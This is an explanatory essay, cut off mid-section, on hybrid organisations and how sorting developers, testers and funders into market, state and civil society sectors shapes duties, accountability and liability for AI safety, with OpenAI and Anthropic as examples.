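# Hybrid organisations and the allocation of responsibility for AI safety

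## What are market, state and civil society organisations, and what is a hybrid?

Social scientists commonly sort organisations into three sectors. The market consists of businesses that sell goods and services for profit. The state consists of bodies that exercise public authority and are funded mainly by taxes. Civil society, which many authors call the third sector or the nonprofit sector, includes associations, charities and other bodies that pursue a cause or serve their members. Organisations in each sector differ in who owns them, how they are funded and whom they answer to. Most people also expect different things of them, wanting a ministry to protect the public, a company to make money within the law, and a charity to stick to its cause.

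A hybrid organisation combines the ownership, control, funding or purposes of more than one sector. Several of the organisations that build or test the most advanced AI systems are hybrids, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former employees of its rival OpenAI who worried about AI safety founded Anthropic in 2021 as a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave control of it to a charitable trust (Hwang and Lund, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, 2025). Whether such a body should carry the safety responsibilities of a business, a charity or some blend of the two depends on what the sectors are and what "responsibility" covers.

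### The three ideal types

*Towards a theory of hybrid organizations* (Billis, 2010) compares the sectors on five elements: who owns an organisation, how its owners govern it, what determines its operational priorities, who does the work, and where its other resources come from. The three columns below describe ideal types, which are deliberately pure models for comparison with real, messier organisations.

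| Element | Market: the firm | State: the bureau | Civil society: the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders | Citizens | Members |
| Governance | Votes in proportion to shares | Public elections | Private elections among members |
| Operational priorities | Market forces and individual choice | Public service and collective choice | Commitment to a distinctive mission |
| Human resources | Paid employees under managers | Paid public servants with legal backing | Members and volunteers |
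| Other resources | Sales and fees | Taxes | Dues, donations and legacies |

A supermarket chain listed on the stock exchange is close to a pure firm. Shareholders elect its directors, with votes in proportion to their shares, and the directors open shops where they expect people to spend money. A town's refuse service is a bureau. Taxes fund it, residents control it indirectly through council elections, and it collects from every street regardless of what the residents there pay. An amateur choir is an association. The singers elect a committee, with one vote each, and support the choir through subscriptions, unpaid work and occasional legacies.

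The member-based association is an imperfect model for civil society organisations. Cornforth and Spear (2010), in *The Governance of Hybrid Organizations*, point out that some nonprofits have no members apart from the board, so the board picks its own successors. Such a board can choose people for their skills and avoids quarrels between factions of members, but it may drift into groupthink and no longer formally answers to any wider group. The management scholar Mintzberg, in *Organizations around Public, Private, Plural*, even says that no one owns an NGO. Hwang and Lund find that self-perpetuating boards also control the nonprofit-run businesses they study, including AI companies, so this variant matters more for AI than the member-based association does.

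Public bodies depart from their model too. Cornforth and Spear cite a British estimate from 2003 that just under a third of the governors in fields such as health, policing and schools were appointed rather than elected. The board of a public body can also rarely act freely, because ministers decide its budget and many of its priorities.

Market, state and civil society organisations also differ in the norms and practices by which their members judge what is proper, which scholars call institutional logics. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2014), the state's logic is based on impartial procedure and democratic control, the market's on competition and growth, and that of nonprofits on altruism, trust between people, and the freedom to take up a cause on one's own initiative. These logics may lead to different judgements of the same decision, such as an engineer's choice to hold back a product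 for another month of tests.

### The rule against distributing profits

Lawyers and economists distinguish nonprofits by a single rule. A nonprofit may earn a profit, and many do, but it must keep that money and spend it on its work rather than pay it out to the people who control it, such as its members, directors or trustees. It can pay managers salaries, benefits and some limited performance pay, but it cannot pay anyone dividends. Henry Hansmann built the leading economic theory of nonprofits on this rule, the "nondistribution constraint", in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980).

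Hansmann's argument starts from purchases that buyers cannot judge. For example, the owner of a for-profit nursing home who cuts the night staff can keep the saving, and the family paying the bills may never find out. The manager of a nonprofit home cannot keep the saving, and so has less reason to make the cut. A family that understands this will prefer the nonprofit, because its legal form reassures them when they cannot inspect the care or bargain over it. Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure, and also applied the idea to hospitals and colleges.

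Because nonprofits may not distribute profits, they have no shareholders with a financial reason to watch the managers. In the United States, state attorneys general are officially responsible for this oversight, but Hwang and Lund write that they generally lack the resources and the incentive to do it carefully. Donors may not pay attention either. Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise when managers serve themselves instead of the people they work for.

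Contract failure also doesn't explain why nonprofits own some businesses whose products customers can easily judge for themselves. A nonprofit foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, and a set of nonprofits owns the furniture company IKEA. Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose, one for which the organisation visibly gives up profit, can make up for the absence of shareholders by guiding managers and motivating staff. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a methodological mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain by cheating.

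Hansmann's theory partly fits AI safety, because customers can hardly inspect the safety of an AI model. But it leaves a further gap, because his customers choose a nonprofit to protect themselves, and an unsafe model may harm people who never bought anything. The rule also applies only to the nonprofit itself, so a company that a nonprofit controls can still pay outside investors. In 2019 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a new for-profit arm whose investors could receive returns up to a cap, with only the profit beyond the cap going to the nonprofit.

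### What counts as a hybrid

Research on hybrids has grown quickly, from 23 articles in a large citation index for 2001 to 364 for 2021, according to *Hybrid Organizations* (Hallonsten and Thomasson, 2024). The problem with the concept is that nearly every organisation combines features of more than one sector. A supermarket obeys food law, for example, and a choir sells tickets. Hallonsten and Thomasson accept that probably all organisations are hybrids to some extent, but add that most still belong mainly to one sector, for example because of who owns them. Billis holds more firmly that a hybrid keeps one prime sector.

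Billis offers a workable threshold, which is that a hybrid must have *significant* characteristics of more than one sector. A choir that sells tickets falls short of this, because the sales do not change who owns it or what it is for. The foundation trusts of Britain's National Health Service, described by Cornforth and Spear, are a clearer case. They are public bodies, but local people and staff elect most of a board of governors, who then appoint the non-executive directors, much as in a co-operative. Another example is the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a nonprofit hospital system worth billions of dollars. It has beaten its regional competitors nearly to the point of monopoly, but according to Nonprofit Quarterly, patients still see it as providing care without a profit motive.

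Such mixtures are not rare. According to figures that Hwang and Lund cite, about 1,400 Danish foundations that own businesses account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity. Some organisations gradually become hybrids as they take in more money from another sector. Others, such as Anthropic, are founded as hybrids, and Billis calls these "enacted" hybrids.

In a partnership, two or more organisations work together, but each keeps its own board, owners and purpose. When a government institute and an AI company agree to test a model jointly, for example, they remain separate organisations and either can withdraw. A hybrid organisation combines features of different sectors under one controlling body. Usage varies (Hallonsten and Thomasson include public-private partnerships among hybrids), but the distinction matters for responsibility because partners can agree in writing who does what,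 while the directors of a hybrid may have to weigh the mission against the revenue themselves. Cornforth and Spear note that charities which trade often ease this tension by moving the business into a subsidiary. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, but as long as the charity controls it, the two together form one hybrid organisation.

AI has four main kinds:

- A charity-controlled company is a business under the control of a nonprofit, as at OpenAI.
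- A public benefit corporation with a trust, as at Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those it affects and a stated public purpose, and in whose control a trust has a share.
- A state-funded laboratory develops or studies AI with public money while drawing staff, equipment or partners from industry.
- A nonprofit assessor is a civil society body that tests commercial developers' models, or audits their safety practices, and usually needs those developers' consent to get at the models.

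### Duty, accountability and liability

"Responsible" can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. One is having a duty, the task of preventing a harm. Whoever has the duty to test a model has it before anything goes wrong.

Accountability concerns past conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose mismanagement but usually must rely on parliament to press for a remedy.

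Under this definition, publishing a safety report does not by itself make a company accountable. Bovens regards transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because there may be no particular body able to question the report. Consulting the public before a decision does not count as accountability either. The obligation does not have to come from the law, however. A developer that submits to a voluntary audit is accountable to the auditor if the auditor can question and judge it and the developer may face consequences.

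Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be punished for a harm or a breach. It overlaps with accountability, since a court is a forum and damages are a consequence, but either can occur without the other. A minister who resigns over a scandal has been held accountable but may have no legal liability. Liability can also arise where nobody neglected a duty. Under strict liability, a producer must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

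The sectors differ in their forums, the groups that hold their leaders to account. Shareholders question a firm's directors, voters and parliaments question a bureau's officials, and members question an association's committee. When a self-selecting charitable board heads a company, shareholders have less control, and no membership takes their place. Courts, regulators and the press can still hold the board to account, but they did not choose it and ordinarily cannot replace it.

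### Six tasks of AI safety

Responsibility for AI safety as a whole is too large a thing to assign to anyone. It breaks down into six tasks:

1. Setting limits: deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, and which abilities in a model call for which safeguards.
2. Testing: finding out what a model can do and whether it stays within the limits.
3. Securing the model: guarding its weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself, against theft and misuse.
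4. The stop decision: halting the training or release of a model on safety grounds.
5. Reporting incidents: telling authorities, other developers or the public when something has gone wrong.
6. Compensating victims: paying the people whom a model has harmed.

The first four are duties in the ordinary sense. Reporting is also a duty, but it mainly serves accountability, because a forum cannot ask about an incident it never hears of. Compensation falls under liability.

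One body need not perform all six, and often no single body could. An outside assessor can test a model, but only those who control the company or its computers can stop the training. A legislature can set limits for every developer in the country but cannot guard their model weights. An assessor that lives on grants could not afford to compensate people for much harm. Mixing sectors probably makes the most difference to the decision to stop. Halting a release costs revenue, so directors who answer to shareholders have a reason to press on. Much of the case for giving a charity control rests on the hope that its board would feel less of that pressure.

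### Three ways to assign the tasks

Under the binary view, each organisation belongs wholly to one sector, which determines its duties. Applying this view to a charity-controlled AI company means first deciding whether it is a business or a charity. If it is a business, it has the same duties as other businesses, and the public relies on the state to set the limits. If it is a charity, its board has a duty to pursue the mission itself, and the officials who supervise charities are a natural choice to hold it to account. Everyone can know the rules in advance, but an organisation on the border may end up with duties that suit only part of it.

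A hybrid organisation belongs to several sectors at once, so its duties depend on how it combines them. Working them out involves asking who appoints the directors, who can claim the profits, and which purpose prevails when purposes conflict. For a charity with an operating company, the answers might make the charity's board responsible for deciding whether to stop an AI project, and the operating company responsible for compensation because it earns the money. This takes longer than assigning the organisation to a single sector, and a reorganisation can change the result.

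Functional assignment gives a duty to whoever performs an activity, whatever their sector. If training a large model carries a duty to test it, then a listed company, a ministry and a charity that train such models must all test them, and none can escape the duty by changing its legal form. But identifying the developer does not establish which people inside it must act, or whether it has the funds to pay a victim. Those questions depend on its owners, its board and its money. A lawmaker can therefore assign duties by function and still hold either the binary or the hybrid picture of the organisation that receives them.

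## Does the three-way division survive organisations that mix the sectors?

The binary picture works only if every organisation falls into one sector. The hybrid picture also depends on the sectors, because describing a mixture requires knowing what went into it. Scholars who study hybrids disagree about whether the three-way division is firm enough to support either picture. Some keep the division and place hybrids within or beside it, while others prefer a scale or a list of the norms that people in an organisation follow.

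### Between market and hierarchy

The economist Oliver Williamson started from a different contrast, between markets, where separate parties trade at a price, and hierarchies, such as firms, where managers give orders. *Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) treats the hybrid as a third general form alongside these two. In a fast-food franchise, for example, the restaurant owner and the brand owner remain separate businesses, but a long-term contract ties them together far more closely than a shop is tied to its customers.

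The three forms respond differently to unexpected events. If the price of beef doubles, a buyer on the open market can go elsewhere, and a manager inside a firm can order a change of menu, but the franchise partners have to negotiate. Their contract leaves some room for adjustment, obliges a partner who wants new terms to disclose the reasons, and provides for arbitration if the two cannot agree. Williamson also compared the three forms on how much administration they need and how directly people profit from their own efforts, and he gave hybrids intermediate values throughout. According to Ménard (2021), in *Hybrids*, Williamson thought in 1975 that such arrangements were unstable, but by 1985 he accepted that they were common.

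Skelcher and Smith (2014), in *Theorizing Hybridity*, object that this treats market and hierarchy as the two ends of a line and everything between them as a hybrid. Hardly any real arrangement sits exactly at either end, so most would count as hybrids and the label would hardly help to tell them apart.

Williamson insisted that the hybrid was "not a loose amalgam of market and hierarchy", and Ménard's definition supports him. Suppose that each of two airlines has a main asset, its routes, and a smaller one, its booking system. The booking systems bring in extra money only if the airlines use them jointly. A merger would secure the joint use, but the owners of each airline would lose their separate claim to the profits from its routes. An alliance lets the airlines pool the booking systems while still competing over routes. Partners in a hybrid like this remain legally distinct, keep control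 of their key assets and share only some decisions. Neither can adapt alone or give the other orders.

This definition excludes many arrangements that the vaguer one would include, but it also excludes most of the organisations that matter here. In his 2009 Nobel lecture, Williamson focuses on contractual relations and how transactions differ, regardless of the sector the parties belong to. In his scheme, a ministry, a supermarket chain and a large charity are all hierarchies, and a charity that fully controls a company forms one larger hierarchy with it. Ménard's hybrid is closer to a partnership between organisations. Williamson's scheme thus neither supports nor refutes the three-way division. Other authors borrowed his intermediate form and applied it to the state, the market and the community, but in Skelcher and Smith's view they lost its theoretical foundation in doing so.

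### Organisations that governments create

Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, studied organisations that governments set up outside the ordinary civil service. His best-known cases are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders. In *Hybrid Organizations and the Alignment of Interests*, Koppell describes them as profit-seeking companies with private stockholders, which Congress created to help meet the country's housing needs. He defines a hybrid as an organisation that a government created for a specific policy purpose and that has private owners, earns revenue to cover its costs, or both.

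Skelcher and Smith read this as making hybrids a category separate from both government departments and private firms. Separating them makes sense if hybrids also behave differently. For *The Politics of Quasi-Government*, Koppell compared hybrids with traditional agencies in housing, export promotion and international development, and concluded that governments find hybrids harder to control, largely because they behave like regulated organisations rather than extensions of an agency. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly goes further and describes government-sponsored enterprises and quangos, the British term for semi-independent public bodies, as a "unique organizational sector".

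The members of this supposed sector have little in common. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* uses one heading for Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with stockholders; the National Park Foundation, a charity that raises money for national parks; and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. The report has to divide them into several categories before it can describe them. We can't tell whether anyone can take a profit from an organisation just by knowing that Congress or an agency backs it.

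Koppell's definition also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers only organisations that a government created, and private founders set up both companies. A separate category for such companies would need a criterion other than their origin.

### One home sector, or none

*The Symbiotic Relationship between Social Enterprise and Hybridity* (Billis 2013) describes a "prime accountability" theory, in which every hybrid has one prime sector whose principles it still follows. Which sector is prime depends less on the size of each activity than on who has the final say when principles conflict. Suppose that an amateur choir opens a café that grows to bring in most of the choir's money. If the singers can still vote to close the café because it takes up their rehearsal room, the organisation remains an association, but if investors in the café can evict the singers, it has become a firm.

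This keeps the three-way division intact while allowing for much mixing. Billis distinguishes shallow hybrids, where the mixing is modest, from entrenched ones, where it reaches both governance and daily operations. A choir that hires a bookkeeper is at most a shallow hybrid. If the café's investors gained seats on its committee, the mixing would be entrenched.

However, the final say is sometimes divided between sectors. A charity might appoint the directors of a company whose investors can veto a merger and whose largest customer, a ministry, can veto the sale of its technology abroad. Ownership may not settle which sector an organisation belongs to either, since a nonprofit with a self-selecting board has no electorate of the kind that Billis's model of the association assumes. One can still place the organisation in civil society because of its mission, but the classification then depends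 entirely on the mission, which the board can interpret.

Brandsen, van de Donk and Putters (2005), in *Griffins or chameleons?*, doubt that the sectors can be cleanly divided. They find the third sector fragmented and constantly changing, and the community, the market and the state equally hard to define. If so, calling a charity "partly market" only explains one unclear term with another. They see hybridity as permanent and inevitable in the third sector, and question whether ever more refined classifications could capture it. They think researchers should instead study how people inside these organisations reason about and respond to competing pressures. Denis, Ferlie and van Gestel, in *Understanding Hybridity in Public Organizations*, similarly think that reliance on ideal types has hidden a growing variety in public services.

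Skelcher and Smith share the interest in how people reason, but reject the word "inevitable". Anheier and Krlev (2014), in *Welfare Regimes, Policy Reforms, and Hybridity*, give a reason to doubt the word "permanent" too. They argue that an organisation stays hybrid only while it has several groups of stakeholders and several objectives. A charity that trains unemployed people might start selling their work to cover its costs, then favour the trainees who work fastest, and finally stop training anyone and become an ordinary business. Anheier and Krlev expect this to happen more in Britain and the United States, where market pressure on welfare services is strong, and expect fewer but more stable hybrids in Sweden. They base these expectations on classifications of welfare states, not on a count of organisations that stopped being hybrid.

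Both sides could be right, because Brandsen and colleagues are writing about a sector, and Anheier and Krlev about the organisations in it. The third sector may always contain hybrids, even if many individual organisations revert to a single purpose. The individual organisation matters more for assigning duties, and it would be unwise to rely on its balance between mission and revenue unless something keeps that balance in place.

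Brandsen and colleagues consider the sectors inseparable, but their definition of hybrids, which Karré quotes, refers to mixtures of "pure and incongruous origins", of ideal types and of cultures. They therefore still need the sectors, or something like them, to say what is mixed.

### Public by degrees

Barry Bozeman's *All Organizations Are Public* (1987) treats organisations as public to different degrees, rather than as either public or private. Governments regulate, fund, license or buy from nearly everyone, so political authority affects every organisation to some extent, which Bozeman calls its publicness. Economic authority, which comes from owners and customers, makes an organisation more private. A supermarket that obeys food law is slightly public, while an arms manufacturer that sells only to the defence ministry is much more so, although shareholders own both. An organisation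 can also be more public in one respect than in another, like a university that depends on state grants but chooses its own governors.

This view accommodates hybrids by placing every organisation on a scale of publicness instead of in a category, but the scale does not show where a duty should begin. If a law applied to "public" organisations, someone would have to choose a threshold and decide how much a state grant should count compared with a state-appointed director. Two organisations might also be equally public but have nothing else in common.

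Publicness also has little room for civil society. The singers in a choir take part because they care about it, and neither the state nor an owner tells them to. *A Framework for Exploring the Degree of Hybridity in Social Entrepreneurship* describes recent work that uses a different scale, from a strong social logic to a strong economic one, but this leaves out the authority of the state. A scale that covered everything would need three end points, which would look much like the three sectors.

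### Several logics in one organisation

Skelcher and Smith think most of this literature describes mixtures without explaining how they arise. They start from institutional logics and, following earlier sociologists, list seven "institutional orders", each with its own logic: the market, the state, the community, the family, religion, the profession and the corporation. The orders differ in what makes an action legitimate and who has authority. In a profession, legitimacy comes from personal expertise and authority lies with the professional association, while in the market, legitimacy comes from the share price and authority lies with active shareholders.

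Skelcher and Smith define a hybrid as an organisation that combines several logics, so that its members have several identities. A doctor who manages a hospital department is both a professional and an official, and the two roles may call for different decisions about the same patient. *Hybridity in public organisations* similarly defines a hybrid as an organisation that has to play two or more games at once.

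People can resist these logics. When the provincial government of Alberta tried to make health care more business-like, doctors saw that the reform would turn them from independent professionals into agents of the managers. They obstructed it, and eventually learned to look compliant while keeping their clinical freedom, which an organisation chart of the reformed system would not have shown.

Skelcher and Smith distinguish five types of hybrid by how the logics fit together. They draw their examples from nonprofits, but do not think the types are specific to one sector.

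| Type | How the logics fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segmented | Different units of one organisation follow different logics | An American social services charity earns 80% of its revenue from its own businesses, which have separate budgets and goals |
| Segregated | Separate but linked organisations follow different logics | The charity Share Our Strength has a for-profit subsidiary, Community Wealth Ventures |
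| Assimilated | One logic stays dominant, but the organisation adopts some practices or symbols of another | A charity talks to its funders about performance targets but manages its staff as paternalistically as before |
| Blended | Elements of several logics merge into a new one | A community organisation in Hartford, Connecticut, trains disadvantaged young people in a restaurant, using sales, government contracts and foundation money |
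| Blocked | The organisation cannot resolve the conflict and stalls | The volunteers who founded a community health agency, and still sit on its board, clash with a new director who wants it to grow |

Whether a hybrid is segregated or blended depends on what its people do, so its legal structure is only a first clue. A charity with a company beneath it, as at OpenAI, looks segregated, while a company whose directors must balance profit and purpose themselves, as at Anthropic, looks like an attempt at a blend. But a subsidiary whose managers think exactly like the charity's trustees does not separate two logics, and a single company may separate them in two departments whose staff barely speak to each other.

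Skelcher and Smith also propose four conditions that affect which type emerges. The first is the strength of the norms attached to each logic. Where these norms are strong, they expect separate organisations rather than separate units, because each activity must visibly follow its own rules. A charity can run a small clothing stall as a unit, but as the trading grows, tax and charity law give it further reasons to set up a subsidiary.

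The second condition is the distance between the identities that the logics offer. People will find it hard to accommodate a logic that requires them to become something very different from what they thought they were, which makes a blocked hybrid more likely. The third condition, members' commitment to their values, may reduce that risk. Skelcher and Smith expect committed people to comply on the surface, which keeps important outsiders satisfied, while protecting their core practices. The result is an assimilated hybrid. Finally, they associate blended hybrids with turbulent surroundings, where old models fit badly and there is more room to invent new ones.

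Skelcher and Smith present this as a research agenda, and their examples illustrate the hypotheses without testing them. Testing them would be difficult. The strength of an organisation's norms depends partly on how members perceive them, so a researcher who inferred it from the existence of a subsidiary would be reasoning circularly. An organisation could also fit several types at once, for instance by keeping its trading in a subsidiary while adopting the state's language of targets. This overlap makes the classification hard to refute, as does Skelcher and Smith's allowance that there may be further types.

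### Do logics replace the sectors?

Skelcher and Smith believe that their approach frees the study of hybrids from "the state–market–community triptych". Yet the state, the market and the community are three of the seven orders on their list. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Hybrids and Competing Logics* even describes institutional logics as the organising principles of "a particular sector or organizational community". The theory still depends on the sectors in one sense, because one must already know how people in markets behave to say that a charity has adopted a market logic.

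The four other orders add something that the three-way division and a table of owners and funders both leave out. Engineers who refuse to sign off a bridge may be following the standards of their profession, which they would take with them to any employer, rather than the state, the market or a charitable mission. The same could be true of people who test AI models. If so, a company and a ministry that hire testers from the same profession might get more similar work from them than their sectors would suggest.

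A drawback of the longer list, though, is that its length isn't fixed. Two of Skelcher and Smith's five types rest partly on examples of a "democracy logic", which appears in an older list of institutional orders but not among the seven. Their blended type produces a new "social enterprise logic". If researchers can add a logic whenever an organisation behaves unexpectedly, they will always find a mixture. The three sectors are cruder, but they limit what researchers can claim to have found.

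Logics help to explain why a project manager and a safety researcher in the same building disagree about a delay, but not which of them can overrule the other, who may sell the company, or where the profits go. Those facts depend on ownership and law, for which the three-sector division works better. Skelcher and Smith's theory therefore replaces the three sectors as an account of how people in hybrids behave, but not as an account of who controls the organisation.

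### An invented testing nonprofit

An invented example shows how far the theories diverge. A few scientists set up a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It has no members, and its board members choose their own successors. Half of its income comes from government contracts, 30% from donations and 20% from fees that AI companies pay for tests.

Williamson's approach would classify each of the nonprofit's dealings separately. A ministry that orders a standard test at a fixed price is buying on a market. If an AI company gives the testers early access and both sides revise the tests as the model changes, their agreement is much closer to a hybrid. The nonprofit itself is a hierarchy because a director instructs paid staff, regardless of where its income comes from. It is not a hybrid under Koppell's definition either, because private people founded it. If a ministry had set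 it up to carry out public policy, it could well have qualified, even with the same staff and income.

Billis would class the nonprofit as a civil society organisation that has become a hybrid. Its mission sets the priorities and nobody can take out a profit, but half of its money comes from the state and it also earns substantial fees. Brandsen and colleagues would find this mixture unremarkable and be more interested in how the staff cope with it, for instance when a ministry wants to publish a result that a company wants to keep secret. Bozeman would call the nonprofit fairly public because of its government contracts, and more public than a rival funded by donations.

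Skelcher and Smith could not classify the nonprofit from its accounts. It is segmented if one team does the commercial work under its own budget, and segregated if that team moves into a subsidiary. It is assimilated if the staff write reports in the language of government targets but otherwise work like academics. It is blended if they develop a shared idea of what a good public tester does, and blocked if they argue for months about whether to accept company money at all.

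The theories diverge further if the nonprofit's funding or control changes. In the middle column below, company fees rise to 60% of its income, while government contracts fall to 25% and donations to 15%. In the right-hand column, its income is unchanged, but the ministry gains the power to appoint the board.

| Theory | Company fees rise to 60% | The ministry appoints the board |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | No change, unless the terms of the contracts change | The ministry and the nonprofit move towards a single hierarchy |
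| Koppell | Still outside the category | Still outside, because private people founded it |
| Billis | Still mainly civil society, if the board and mission hold | Probably a state hybrid |
| Brandsen and colleagues | Still a mixture | Still a mixture |
| Bozeman | Less public | More public |
| Skelcher and Smith | A stronger market logic, and perhaps a subsidiary | A stronger state logic, and perhaps deadlock |

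Under Billis's definition only the new board would matter, whereas under Bozeman's the new income would matter too. A law that imposed a duty on "hybrid organisations" could therefore cover this nonprofit or miss it, depending on whose definition the drafters had in mind. They would do better to name the feature that concerns them, such as a ministry-appointed board or fees from the companies whose models the organisation tests.

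### What the division is still good for

The three sectors don't work as categories for whole organisations, but they still work well for an organisation's parts, such as its ownership and income. Records usually show whether an organisation is owned by shareholders, citizens, members or no one, and what share of its income comes from sales, taxes and gifts. The parts may belong to different sectors, as they do in the testing nonprofit, and the sectors still have meaning.

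The ideal types can serve this purpose only if they are reasonably clear. *Between Markets and Hierarchies* argues that loose definitions of the firm and the market cause much of the difficulty in classifying what lies between them. A loose definition of civil society creates the same problem, so a description of a hybrid should specify whether its nonprofit part has members or a self-selecting board.

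Some organisations also mix sectors without losing a clear main purpose. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Hybrids, Hybridity, and Hype* gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which combines several professional logics to pursue one primary mission. Billis's prime sector is a good summary of such an organisation, though not a full description.

Sorting a hybrid's parts also shows where pressure on it is likely to come from. If an AI company asks the testing nonprofit to soften a report, refusing would lose the nonprofit at most 20% of its income, whereas refusing the same request from the ministry could lose it half. Calling the organisation a charity, or simply a hybrid, would hide that difference.

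## How does classifying an organisation change what it is held responsible for?

Suppose a research foundation controls a company that is training a large language model. A ministry pays for a third of the work, and outside investors pay for the rest in return for a share of the profits. Two weeks before the planned release, a tester finds that the model can help an amateur break into hospital computers. Someone has to decide whether to hold the model back. Whether that duty belongs to the foundation, the company or the ministry depends partly on how the people who wrote the rules classified them.

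### From a label to a duty

A classification affects responsibility in four steps:

1. It fixes who is on the list of actors. A code of conduct for "governments, businesses and civil society" has an obvious place for the ministry and the company. The foundation goes under civil society, if the drafters think of it at all.
2. It gives each actor default duties. Most people expect governments to set rules, businesses to make safe products, and charities to speak up for the public. The foundation therefore gets the task of watching AI companies, although it controls one.
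3. It exempts actors from the duties of other sectors. If only businesses have to test their models, the foundation has no such duty, even though its board could order a test or cancel one.
4. It settles before whom each actor answers. The company answers to its shareholders and to market regulators, the ministry to parliament, and the foundation to an official who supervises charities and may know nothing about AI.

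Drafters can override these defaults, for instance by extending the duty to test to whoever controls the company. But they must first notice the need for this, and a list of sectors gives them little reason to look for a business's owner in another sector. If they leave the foundation off the list, it has no duties, so no forum has anything to question it about.

### Proposals that divide the work by sector

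Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, examine how businesses and civil society can reduce the risks of AI where governments are too slow to do so alone. Their report for the research organisation RAND draws on published literature, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. They propose three roles:

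- **Managing technical risks.** Leading AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI in high-risk settings could set up separate risk teams, give staff a formal route for taking concerns to the top, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Smaller users could start by naming a responsible executive and listing where they use AI.
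- **Shaping incentives.** Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could make safety a condition of doing business.
- **Supporting social stability.** Employers, philanthropies, unions, professional bodies and community organisations could plan for changes in the workforce, pay for retraining, and give the public credible information.

The company in the example clearly belongs under technical risks, but the foundation is harder to place. It would pay for retraining if classed as a philanthropy, and ask about safety before investing if classed as an investor, but neither task quite fits a board that can forbid a release.

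The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has published two reports that also cover governments, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The table compares the duties in these reports with RAND's.

| Group | Cibralic and colleagues | World Internet Conference, 2025 | World Internet Conference, 2026 |
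|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Outside the framework | Laws, and systems for testing and certifying high-risk AI | Basic requirements, and coordination when major risks arise |
| Businesses | Risk teams and safety cases; safety terms in purchasing, investment and insurance | Safety in design, risk assessment in use, disclosure and audits | Evaluation, mitigation, record-keeping and incident response |
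| Research bodies | No separate group | Independent tests and long-term forecasts | Evaluation methods and independent verification |
| Civil society | Retraining, local resilience and public information | Research, advocacy, education and outside supervision | Reports of risks and harm; public oversight |

Some of the reports' own contributors do not fit neatly into such a table. The state-owned companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom contributed to both reports. As businesses, they should submit to audits, and the Chinese government should make sure that they do, but it also owns them. A research institute that trains its own models has a similar problem, because the 2025 report would make it an independent tester of systems like its own.

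The 2026 report tries to address this by basing responsibility on each actor's "actual control" over models and their uses, its access to information and capacity to respond. It also asks evaluators to explain their conflicts of interest, which would be unnecessary if evaluators were always independent of developers. But it still assigns tasks by sector. An actor that controls a model but is not part of the business that built it would have to infer its duties from the general principle.

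Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, give civil society a more combative role. They worry that states competing for economic growth will align themselves with AI companies, and want civil society to act as a counterpower to both. This role suits a campaign group funded by small donations, but the foundation in the example would have to act as a counterpower to its own company, whose profits it may need. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro recognise that independence costs money, and call for sustainable funding to protect it.

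### Longer lists and blurred roles

A list of actors can divide a company into the groups within it. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Schuett, 2021) summarises a paper that Schuett wrote with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum on nine types of actor inside and outside AI companies. Managers can set policies and create oversight committees, workers can put pressure on managers, and investors can replace the board or sue. Business partners, competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the media and the public can influence companies in other ways.

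One of their cases is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone videos, in which Google took part. Google employees leaked information about the project to the media and, after the press reported it, signed an open letter against the project. Google's managers then withdrew from it. A list by sector would have shown a business working for a government department, but not the employees who changed the outcome.

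However, Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe opportunities rather than duties. Google's employees could put pressure on managers, but it does not follow that they would have been to blame for keeping quiet. Anyone who turned the nine types of actor into a list of responsible parties would still have to decide what each must do.

Lists of organisations by sector also have no place for bodies that several sectors set up together, even though each partner fits on the list. *AI for the Public Sector* (Mikhaylov, Esteve and Campion, 2018) describes such centres on several continents. The partners of Ireland's Insight Centre for Data Analytics, for example, include universities, a government department, two city councils and the technology companies Cisco and Intel.

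Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, found similar mixing in how governments planned to oversee AI. She analysed twelve national AI strategies published between 2017 and 2019, including those of Canada, China, France and South Korea. She studied hybrid *governance*, in which public and private bodies steer a field together, so the individual bodies need not be hybrids. South Korea's committee had 25 members from the private sector and five government officials. Across the twelve countries, industry generally held at least a third of the seats on the bodies overseeing AI, while NGOs and rights groups were not equally represented.

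Radu found that most strategies left the roles of government and industry vague, which she calls "functional indetermination". They created councils and expert groups without specifying their powers, and did not make clear who would write the rules or for how long. This made accountability hard to establish. Radu considers the vagueness deliberate, but her evidence is the wording of the finished strategies, which could also have resulted from haste or disagreement among the drafters.

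### Duties that fall to no one

Dividing organisations into two sectors fails when an organisation lacks the features that its sector's checks rely on, because nobody may be able to hold it to account. The best-documented example is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which administers the internet's address directory.

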